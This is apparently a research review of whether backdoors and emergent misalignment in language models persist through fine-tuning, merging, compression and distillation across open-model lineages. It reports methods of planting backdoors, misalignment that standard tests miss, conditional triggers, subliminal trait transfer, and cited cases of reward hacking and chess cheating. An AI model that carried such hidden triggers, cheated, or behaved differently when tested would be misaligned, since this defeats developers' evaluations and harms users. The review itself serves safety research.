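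How the researchers planted a backdoor did affect whether it lasted. They took five backdoors that had persisted and planted the same triggers and actions again, using examples written by a different AI model. Both versions worked perfectly at first, but the second fine-tune erased four of the five new ones. As with aligned behaviour, how long a disposition lasts seems to depend partly on how the model learned it. Five pairs are too few to show which difference between the examples mattered.

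The last step of the defence was to unlearn the known backdoor by training on prompts that contained its trigger, paired with harmless behaviour. This removed almost all of the remaining original backdoors, even though the training never included their triggers. In 35 of the 40 runs that the team followed in detail, the original backdoor ended below 5%. These runs disproportionately involved original backdoors that the second fine-tune had already weakened, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the last step.

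The model behaved normally after the clean-up, but the team still found traces of the original trigger in its internal activity. Traces alone don't show that the harmful action could return. Brief retraining, with a clean model as a control, would be a better test of whether the defence had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

Backdoors were harder to displace when several were planted at once. With two to four planted together, a later, unrelated backdoor erased 28 of 78, or about 36%, down from 56%. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or weakened, so the number that fully persisted rose less than this drop suggests. Unlearning one of the group still brought 52 of 60 others below 5%, though a backdoor triggered by internet address was a poor choice to unlearn.

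Training a second backdoor into a model is very different from ordinary fine-tuning, such as adapting the model to work on contracts. It teaches the model to watch for a special condition and then take a surprising action, which is the same skill the first backdoor uses. The second fine-tune may therefore have disturbed the first backdoor more than equally long training on contracts would have. A control with the same amount of clean training and no new backdoor would separate the effect of the new backdoor from that of the extra training.

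### Rough retention figures

Most of these experiments followed a few models and measured how often a trigger worked, so they don't show retention directly. The fraction of the trigger's original success rate that remains is a rough substitute.

| Study | Later training | Fraction of the trigger's success rate left |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Clean fine-tuning, customer service | above 0.90 |
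| Boisvert and colleagues | Clean fine-tuning, web browsing | 1.00 |
| Cui and colleagues | One clean fine-tune | 0.70 |
| Cui and colleagues | Several rounds of fine-tuning | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Clean fine-tuning, three model sizes | 0.08, 0.20 and 0.07 |
| Both agent studies | Reinforcement learning on tasks | about 1 |

In the decontamination experiments, 15 of 100 models kept their backdoors through the second fine-tune, a retention of 0.15, if a backdoor counts as present when its trigger works at least half the time. Counting partial survivors raises retention to 0.25, and also counting the rerouted ones raises it to 0.44. The threshold matters even more for the three programming agents. All three kept their backdoors through clean fine-tuning if the cut-off is 5%, but none did if it is 50%.

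No single value of r fits these results. If r were 0.9, about 35% of lineages would still have the backdoor after ten modifications, and if it were 0.2, about one in ten million would. Multiplying r across modifications is also risky, because the losses don't come at a steady rate. The programming agents lost most of their backdoor in the first round of training, and the rest was hard to remove.

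Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves and followed them through only a few rounds of training, mostly in models with 30 billion weights or fewer. Whether a backdoor takes hold at all also varies by model. Li and colleagues found that attacks that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on recent open models than on earlier ones. They also found that a backdoor reported to spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with one to four billion weights.

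The third premise requires backdoors to survive better than aligned behaviour does under the same modification. Refusals can be compared with backdoors, roughly, by the fraction of the original rate that remains. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 avoided the worst kind of answer to harmful requests about 0.84 times as often as before, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 0.72 times as often. Both fractions are higher than those for backdoors in programming agents and lower than those for customer service and web browsing. The models, amounts of training and scoring methods differ, so the comparison can't settle which disposition is more fragile, but it doesn't show that backdoors generally survive better.

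## Whether broad misalignment lasts

Backdoors last partly because later training rarely includes the trigger. The broad misbehaviour of emergent misalignment usually lacks that protection because it appears in answers to ordinary questions, so almost any later training on decent answers should weaken it. However, one experiment found that broad misalignment is unusually stable, which seems to support the worry that it accumulates.

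### Broad and narrow misalignment under noise

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes harmful in general, when it could learn just to give bad medical advice. Their model, trained on 6,000 examples of such advice, gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. For comparison, they needed a model that had learned to give bad advice only on medical questions.

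Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. When one-sixth of the data was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. Only diluting the bad advice about twelvefold removed the broad misalignment, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The team then added a training penalty for divergence (Kullback–Leibler) between the model's output probabilities on non-medical questions and those of the original chat model. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker one, the model also seemed harmless outside medicine, but broad misalignment appeared when the team scaled up the changes that training had made. The weaker penalty had only suppressed the misalignment,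 so the team used the strong one for their comparisons.

They built three pairs of narrow and broad models. In one pair, training could change only a single vector added to the model's internal activity. Another pair used a very small adapter, and the third used a larger one. All changes were at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

Scaling each trained change up and down showed that the narrow versions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss on the medical data. Even then, their loss was higher than that of the broad versions. To test stability, the team added noise to the trained weights with the formula

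x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

Here x is the trained change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, because (1 − ε²) + ε² = 1, and x′ differs from x only in direction. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ combines 0.8 of x with 0.6 of y. In all three pairs, the loss rose more slowly for the broad version at every noise level, so the broad solution was flatter.

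The team also removed the penalty from the narrowly misaligned models and kept training them on bad medical advice, and they became broadly misaligned. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, so the change could be reversed, but only by deliberate training against it.

It isn't clear why models learn the broad solution. One conjecture is that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions before misbehaving, and that rare failures of recognition greatly increase the training loss. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a broad model gives every token of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives a probability of 0.6 to 95% of the tokens but only 0.001 to the 5% where it fails to recognise the subject. Its average probability is higher,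 at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83. One difficulty with this conjecture is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another is that a model that sometimes mistook other questions for medical ones would have no obvious reason to praise dictators.

The experiment compared two kinds of misalignment, both departures from the same aligned chat model, and did not compare either with alignment. The results show which kind training favours, but not whether that kind would outlast the aligned behaviour it replaced. Testing that would require applying the same noise or fine-tuning to an aligned disposition and a misaligned one and measuring how much of each remained.

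The noise test is indirect evidence even about broad misalignment alone. The team added noise only to the small trained change and measured the loss on bad medical advice. A slow rise in that loss shows that the model is still good at giving bad medical advice, but doesn't quite show that it still misbehaves on other topics. The model also went from narrow to broad misalignment while its training data still rewarded bad advice, whereas fine-tuning on contracts or maths problems would not reward it.

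### Reversal by benign training

Experiments suggest that fine-tuning on benign data easily undoes broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 training steps on about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the figures as 30 steps and 0%.

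Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%. But the model trained this way was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses the bad training more fully, while data from other domains mainly suppresses its spread to other subjects. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps. They also warned that light fine-tuning might not fix other forms of misalignment.

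One reason for the quick recovery may be that the bad training leaves the mechanisms behind the model's good behaviour largely intact. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies features, meaning patterns of internal activity, that had weakened in misaligned models. Strengthening some of these made the models behave well again. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment by adjusting individual features. But the same kind of adjustment produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. If a model can switch easily in either direction, a repaired model may be easy to misalign again.

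The experiment by Rao and colleagues bears on that possibility. Before they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, the repaired model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky financial advice again, which looked like immunity. After they matched the lengths, this training could misalign the repaired model again. Their detailed results are clearer evidence that misalignment can return than that recovery slows. They also tested only one model, with 50 answers to each of eight questions at every checkpoint.

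Rao and colleagues also tested the model on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment mostly affected how the model answered harmless questions. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss this misalignment both before and after corrective training.

In a lineage of models, it matters how long a correction survives later training, as well as how long misalignment does. Anthropic used automated researchers to work on ten alignment failures and described the results as early positive signals, but it did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

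### What remains after 10,000 clean examples

Wang and colleagues mostly tested their repaired model with ordinary questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with much more clean data, then tested for misalignment using prompts that resembled the original bad data.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They tested the models on eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would ask for if it had one wish. They asked each question both on its own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The second form had nothing to do with security but looked like the coding examples.

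After 10,000 clean examples, 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the coding prompt, and almost none were on the plain questions. The team sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three separately trained models, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.8%. The rate with the coding prompt was about ten times the rate on plain questions, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. But it is still very small, and the misaligned answers in one closely examined model came from only two of the eight questions.

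A rate of one answer in about 240 could still matter in a model that answers millions of prompts, if many of them resembled the coding prompt. But it is below 5%, the lowest threshold used earlier for backdoors, so it would not count as a surviving disposition. Retention at that threshold was zero for emergent misalignment planted by fine-tuning and followed by extensive clean training.

The clean conversations came from a dataset meant to demonstrate good behaviour, so this was close to corrective training. Dubiński and colleagues also report consistent results with Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset that removes nearly all visible emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Alpaca also weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, which makes it one of the few modifications tested on both refusals and emergent misalignment. The models differ, so the two results can't be compared directly, but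 they give no reason to think that broad misalignment survives ordinary instruction data better than refusals do.

### Clean data that creates a trigger

Far more misalignment remained when clean and bad examples were in the same dataset. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one pass on each mixture.

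| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to plain questions, GPT-4o | With the coding prompt, GPT-4o | With the coding prompt, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% clean, mixed | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% clean, mixed | below 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 clean examples | near zero | 0.41% | not listed |

A GPT-4o model trained on a dataset that was 90% insecure code passed the ordinary test for misalignment. The 10% of clean data had hidden the misalignment without removing much of it.

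Training on insecure code alone makes these models misbehave on a wide range of subjects, because the data contains no examples of contexts in which they should behave well. When clean conversations are added, the easiest way for a model to fit all the data is to behave badly in contexts that resemble the coding examples and well in those that resemble the conversations. The clean data thus helps create an unintended trigger.

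Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a second dataset with a finer contrast, made up of recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and it scored the same as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. When the same questions mentioned the sea or fish, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip and 4.3% when one wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These answers went well beyond recipes, so the model had learned something broader than putting poison in fish dishes.

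The timing of the clean data probably explains much of the gap between 22.3% and 0.41%. In a mixture, bad coding examples appear until the end of training, and each one reinforces the harmful half of the rule. When the clean data comes afterwards, nothing reinforces that half, and a general shift towards good behaviour gradually weakens it, much as further training disabled the backdoor in the two-weight model.

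Emergent misalignment that shows up everywhere is fragile because almost any clean data trains against it. If training on a mixture of data ties the same misbehaviour to a narrow context, later training that never touches that context may remove less of it. A single modification would then have made a fragile disposition robust, which could matter a good deal for lineages. But Dubiński and colleagues ran the mixing and the later clean training as separate experiments. A direct test would take the model that misbehaved 22.3% of the time and fine-tune it on clean data without coding examples.

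Evidence from inside the models fits the idea that small amounts of bad data leave a hidden effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed even mild misalignment on their standard questions only when the data it was trained on contained at least 25% bad health advice, or 75% insecure code. But an internal feature they associate with a toxic persona became more active with only 5% bad data, when misalignment was still at 0%. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on data with 5% insecure code did misbehave when asked to format answers as Python strings. The standard questions therefore made small proportions of bad data look safer than they were.

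Some attempts to prevent emergent misalignment also create triggers for it. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as part of its normal character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this largely works when the model is later used without a special prompt. But GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code in this way still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, including one that called the model a truth-seeking AI.

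In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When prompted with a distinctive formatting instruction, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated these claims in most runs. But using that same sentence at test time raised the rate to almost 100%, and models told never to adopt unexpected characters also claimed to be Hitler at a substantial rate. Results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the behavior, so the risk seems to depend heavily on wording.

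Less misalignment remained after inoculation when the model trained on answers it had written itself. With one dataset of deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time when given the inoculation prompt, compared with about 22% when it had trained on another model's answers. Harmless variations of the prompt no longer brought out any misalignment. This matters because commercial reinforcement learning generally trains models on their own output.

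Dubiński and colleagues report a case from that more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is graded. After further training on human preferences, the models were still misaligned in some contexts. The effect is therefore not limited to artificial datasets of bad advice.

Reward hacking does not always spread this far. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, though it became more likely to deceive users and undermine oversight. The same toxic-persona feature also became more active. We can't tell from the model's answers to those questions whether it was misaligned in contexts they did not cover or had learned a narrower kind of dishonesty.

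### How common the effect is

Whether emergent misalignment lasts matters less if it is rare. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that it is much rarer than early reports suggested and mostly results from training for too long.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 and 671 billion weights, on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The secure-code versions served as controls, since any narrow fine-tuning can degrade a model's behaviour. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment. The insecure-code versions scored lower by a statistically significant margin in both of two training runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights. For three others, the difference was significant in one run.

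The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, where the original experiment had found it. But that experiment's headline rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen because they drew out interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In the models that became misaligned, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned to write insecure code. Stopping training early avoided it in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. In GPT-4o, where the researchers could not inspect intermediate versions, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default closed about three-quarters of the alignment gap and kept 97.7% of task performance.

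Their second dataset weakens the case. All 12 models became significantly misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, and stopping training early never avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between the training data and the test, which asks about harm and safety. A model that has learned to endanger patients may do badly on such questions without having generalised very far. Even so, the results show that the rarity of misalignment they found with insecure code doesn't hold for every kind of bad data. Larger models were more susceptible with both datasets, and the relationship was stronger with medical advice.

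Early stopping may also hide some misalignment. The early-stopped versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both passed the ordinary test. Under adversarial prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 still behaved much like the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. Early stopping seems to have suppressed the misalignment in Qwen3-235B or left it conditional on the prompt.

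### How broad it is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour spreads outward from the training data and weakens with distance. They dispute the common view that the model has switched to a generally evil character.

To measure distance, they ran the original model, before any bad training, on the training examples and on 822 user prompts, and compared its internal activity on each prompt with its average activity on the training examples. They then trained the model on the bad data and had another model score its answers to the prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the average correlation was only −0.07.

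That correlation seems to overstate how well the scores would predict the result for any single prompt. The team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, and reported the layer of the network with the best result. The pattern did appear across many layers, though. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not consistently show it, and the correlation averaged −0.08 across four such models. Those models also gave harmful answers more often overall. An evil character induced by a prompt therefore seems to differ from misalignment learned through training.

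Conditional misalignment fits this account. Adding a coding template to a question moves the question closer to the insecure code in the model's internal representation, so the answer becomes more harmful. The account may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that secure code repaired the insecure-code model more thoroughly than health advice did. If misbehaviour is strongest near the data that caused it, clean data far from that data has the least effect where most of the misbehaviour remains.

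To test whether format matters, Li, Dai and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. Insecure code may therefore have seemed a weak cause of misalignment in other studies partly because coding examples look unlike the questions researchers use to test for it.

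Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share the same internal direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues found that this depends on the datasets. Models trained on datasets in the form of advice or chat had similar directions, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code, the similarity was about zero.

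They then tried to use the misalignment direction from one model to correct another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A correction that works for misalignment from one source may worsen misalignment from another. The stability that Soligo and colleagues measured in models trained on advice may also not hold for models trained on code.

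These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only very large models are reliably affected. In Li, Dai and colleagues' work, four models of 27 to 32 billion weights trained on insecure code averaged 28 out of 100 for harmfulness on ordinary user prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in models of that size. The two teams mostly used different models and scored the answers differently, and the score of 28 includes any harmfulness that training on secure code would also have caused. The disagreement over how common the effect is can't be settled until someone runs both tests on the same models.

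Even small changes to a test prompt can change the result. The same team added random tokens to the end of eight test questions. This barely changed the questions' meaning, but the harmfulness score for a given question typically varied by 50 to 75 points. An experimenter who tests a parent model and its child with slightly different prompts could mistake that variation for a lost or newly acquired disposition.

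In most of these experiments, another AI model wrote the training examples. Naturally occurring text seems to be a weaker cause of broad misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those most strongly associated with the internal features of misaligned models and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did, even in other models. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

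In the population model, this lowers v, the rate at which models without a disposition acquire it, for people who fine-tune on ordinary human writing. The rate stays higher for those who use synthetic question-and-answer data without checking it. If later users also train on clean instruction data, u, the rate at which models lose the disposition, is high. With an illustrative u of 0.9 and v of 0.01, broad misalignment would settle at about 1% of models. The conditional form could settle at a higher share if its u is lower, but nobody in these experiments measured how fast it disappears under training that avoids its context.

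## How dispositions pass from model to model

Each modification increases a robust disposition's advantage over a fragile one. If the robust one has a 0.95 probability of surviving each modification and the fragile one 0.7, the robust one is about 1.4 times as likely to be present after one modification and about 4.6 times as likely after five. How much robustness matters therefore depends on how many times people modify a model before replacing it.

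### How deep real families are

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models that Hugging Face listed in early February 2026. They linked about 685,000 of them into a network of parent and child models. The network contains about 61,000 base models, 244,000 fine-tuned models, 270,000 adapters, 125,000 quantized models and 14,000 merged models, with some models counted in more than one category.

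In their 2025 data, Laufer and colleagues found some models nearly 40 generations from the top of their family, but very few are close to that deep. They counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains that continue to a grandchild, and 10,965 that continue one generation further. Each fine-tuned model has one parent in this count, so each chain ends in a different model. Subtracting the second count from the first shows that 150,150 of the fine-tuned models, about 79%, are just one generation from the top.

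| Fine-tuning steps from the top of the family | Share of fine-tuned models | Still have the disposition if retention is 0.95 | Still have it if retention is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 90% | 49% |
| 3 or more | 5.7% | 86% or less | 34% or less |
| All fine-tuned models | 100% | about 94% | about 65% |

The last row treats the deepest group as exactly three steps down. If the first model in every family had both a robust backdoor and fragile good behaviour, about 94% of the fine-tuned descendants would have the backdoor and about 65% would still behave well, making the backdoor about one and a half times as common. After 40 steps, 13% of lineages would have the backdoor and fewer than one in a million would still behave well.

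The number of listed steps probably understates the number of modifications. One published link can stand for several rounds of training, and many people don't record which model they started from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looks at what people download instead of what they publish. It attributes 7% of downloads to models that developers had derived two or more times, though its separate figures for second-round methods add up to 16%. On either figure, most downloads are of models close to the top of a family.

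### Many children, few grandchildren

In the network that Wei and colleagues built, 29,286 models have both a parent and a child, which is fewer than one in 20 of the models that descend from another. The rest have no published descendants, so their observed copying rate is zero. If someone trains a backdoor into an ordinary derivative model, that model will most likely have no descendants to inherit it.

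One reason is that people tend to go back to the original. Wei and colleagues measured this with an index adapted from research on scientific citations. For each model with a parent, they looked at the models that appeared in the next 90 days. They counted those built on the model but not its parent (X), those built on the parent but not the model (Z), and those built on both (Y). The index is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

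The index runs from −1, when everyone keeps building on the parent, to 1, when everyone switches to the newer model. If a fine-tuned model gains two children in 90 days while its parent gains 50 others, the score is −48/52, or about −0.92. The average was −0.53, and the distribution's largest peak was at about −1. Positive scores became common only among models with about 150 or more children. The child of a very popular model is almost bound to score low, whatever its merits, but the index still describes where new models come from.

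Descent is also concentrated on a few parents. The largest connected group in the network includes 44% of its models, among them GPT-2, Google's BERT and a Qwen model from Alibaba. None of these three descends from another, but their families are connected because some models have parents in more than one family. Dispositions pass only from parent to child, so a backdoor in GPT-2 could not reach most of the group.

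In families shaped like this, a disposition has little room to build up gradually over a long chain, but one present at the start can spread widely. A robust backdoor in a popular base model would reach nearly all of its thousands of children in a single step, and nearly all later ones too, because people keep building new models from the same parent.

Laufer and colleagues found that child models kept their parent's licence in 85% of 320,065 inheritances and its listed task in 77%. These figures cover what developers write about their models, not how the models behave. But the changes mostly went in the same direction, for example from restrictive licences to permissive ones. If behaviour also changes in a consistent direction, the children of one parent won't lose a disposition independently of one another. Siblings trained on similar instruction data might all lose their refusals, for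 example.

### Direct fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way for dispositions to pass from one model to another. Across experiments, planted backdoors kept anywhere from 7% to 100% of their effect after clean fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also bring out a disposition that the parent did not show. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) describes earlier work in which attackers hid a backdoor in a base model so that it appeared only after somebody fine-tuned the model on their own harmless data. Tests of the parent would not have found it. Retention figures don't cover this case because they include only dispositions present before the modification. In the population model, the backdoor would count as a new acquisition in every child.

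Adapters are now the largest group, and they are normally distributed separately from the models they modify. Li and colleagues list a distinct route of attack in which someone publishes an adapter with a backdoor in it, and other people download it and merge it into their own models. A backdoor can then enter a lineage without having been in any of its earlier members.

### Merging

Averaging the weights of several models dilutes whatever only one of them learned. In the backdoored model with two weights, for example, the trigger had a strength of v = 10 and the bias against giving the harmful answer was b = 4, so the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. Averaging this model with a clean sibling that has v = 0 and the same b gives v = 5, and the trigger works 73% of the time. With two clean siblings the rate falls to 34%, and with three to 18%.

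Real merging methods are more selective than a plain average. Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that common methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its skills. Dilution can weaken aligned behaviour too, as it did when Peng and colleagues mixed too much of the base model into Llama-2-7B-chat.

When models are merged, whether the parents share a disposition probably matters more than how robust it is. Most chat models refuse dangerous requests, so a merge of several chat models inherits refusals from all of them. Merging should do more to weaken a backdoor that someone planted in only one parent. But if the backdoor was already in the base model that all the parents share, every parent has it and averaging doesn't dilute it. Merging would then favour the dispositions that are hardest for a hobbyist to notice, because all the related models behave the same way. However, merged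 models are only about 2% of derivatives, so merging can't have much influence on the population unless it becomes more popular.

### Compression

Quantized models usually have no descendants. In the family descended from IBM's Granite model, the base model had 18 children, 13 of them quantized. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues left quantized models out of their main analysis because they so rarely branch. Compression is therefore usually the last change made to a published model before someone runs it.

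To estimate the size of the disturbance roughly, suppose a crude method rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values covering a range of six standard deviations. The values are then 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the typical rounding error is 0.4/√12, or about 12% of the typical size of a weight. With 256 values, it falls to about 0.7%. Practical methods do better by choosing a separate scale for each small group of weights.

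These errors point in nearly random directions, so how well a behaviour withstands random noise in the weights should predict its survival under compression better than its survival under training. This favours aligned behaviour more than the argument implies, because in tests by Peng and colleagues, refusals withstood moderate noise much better than they withstood harmful training. If refusals are fragile mainly under training, compression gives a robust backdoor little advantage over them.

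### Distillation and traits that travel through numbers

In distillation, a student model picks up dispositions that show in the teacher's answers, and a developer can guard against the bad ones by filtering the data. Filtering by content does not help against subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to the student through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and the experimenters discard any output that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of these lists, without the system prompt. In many cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more frequently than before.

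A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its liking for cats depends on b alone. Training the teacher to like cats raises b to 1, which also changes its numbers, since a + b is now 1. A student with the same starting point trains only on the teacher's numbers. Because both weights affect the numbers equally, training brings the student's a + b up to 1 by raising each weight to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats.

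The general argument is similar. Let δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step to reduce the squared difference between their outputs moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of that step and δ is proportional to the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. So the first step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts were about.

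The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. In the toy model, a student with a different base model might like cats in proportion to a − b. It would learn the same numbers and end with both weights at 0.5, so its liking for cats would be zero.

Liking cats is a simple trait that a system prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to the ones that matter for misalignment, with teachers and students from the same base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French. Afterwards, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. For female names that the teacher had not seen in training, the rate was 20.2%.

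In another test, a teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers had adjusted the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unadjusted or randomly adjusted teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

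So a conditional disposition and a tendency to cheat can both pass through lists of numbers, though in weakened form. The French backdoor would count as lost under a 50% threshold and as present under a 5% threshold. If a second student, trained on the first, also kept about a quarter of the effect, the trigger would work about 6% of the time after two rounds.

The backdoor result also relied on the student learning from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, not just from the tokens it chose. People can see these probabilities when they distil their own model or an open one, but commercial services usually show much less. In a test of a different kind of skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, students learned part of the skill from the probabilities but only the answer format from the chosen tokens.

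### How reliable the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artefact of adapters. They trained students with adapters of different ranks, meaning with more or fewer extra weights. Transfer was strongest at a middling rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, an openly documented model with 160 million weights. Nief and colleagues mainly used chat models with four and seven billion weights. The Pythia result shows at least that adapters aren't strictly necessary. Even if the effect were limited to adapters, that would not be very reassuring, because adapters are so common in practice.

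Nief and colleagues' other finding, which matters more for lineages, is that a trait can become conditional on a context the student saw in training, much like the misalignment that appeared only with coding prompts. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. With no system prompt, the rate was 13.0%. With the prompt that its developer normally supplies, the rate was 0.9%, so a tester using that prompt would have concluded that the student disliked wolves.

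Vir and Bhatnagar tested how much data it takes to pass on a disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to be sycophantic, agreeing with users' false statements, and had it write lists of random numbers. Then they trained copies of a well-behaved version on between 100 and 8,000 of these lists. Sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 lists and stayed within about ten points of that with more. Scores for truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities fell, especially beyond 500 lists.

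There is only weak evidence for a sharp threshold, where a little contaminated data has no effect and slightly more has nearly the full effect. The next smallest dataset had 100 lists, so the jump could be anywhere between 100 and 250. The answers were scored by an automatic measure of sentence similarity, which can easily confuse agreeing with a claim and correcting it. The students also trained only on the sycophantic teacher's lists, so the result doesn't show what 250 such lists would do among a million clean examples.

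### When a new base model ends the lineage

The main objection to the idea of accumulation is that developers keep training new base models from random weights, so a backdoor in an old model's weights cannot pass directly into a new one. Wei and colleagues divide the history of open models at three major releases: Meta's Llama 1 in early 2023, its Llama 3 in the spring of 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 a year later. So a new family that many people wanted to build on arrived about once a year. If most developers move to the new family, a disposition in the old one becomes rarer no matter how well it survives fine-tuning.

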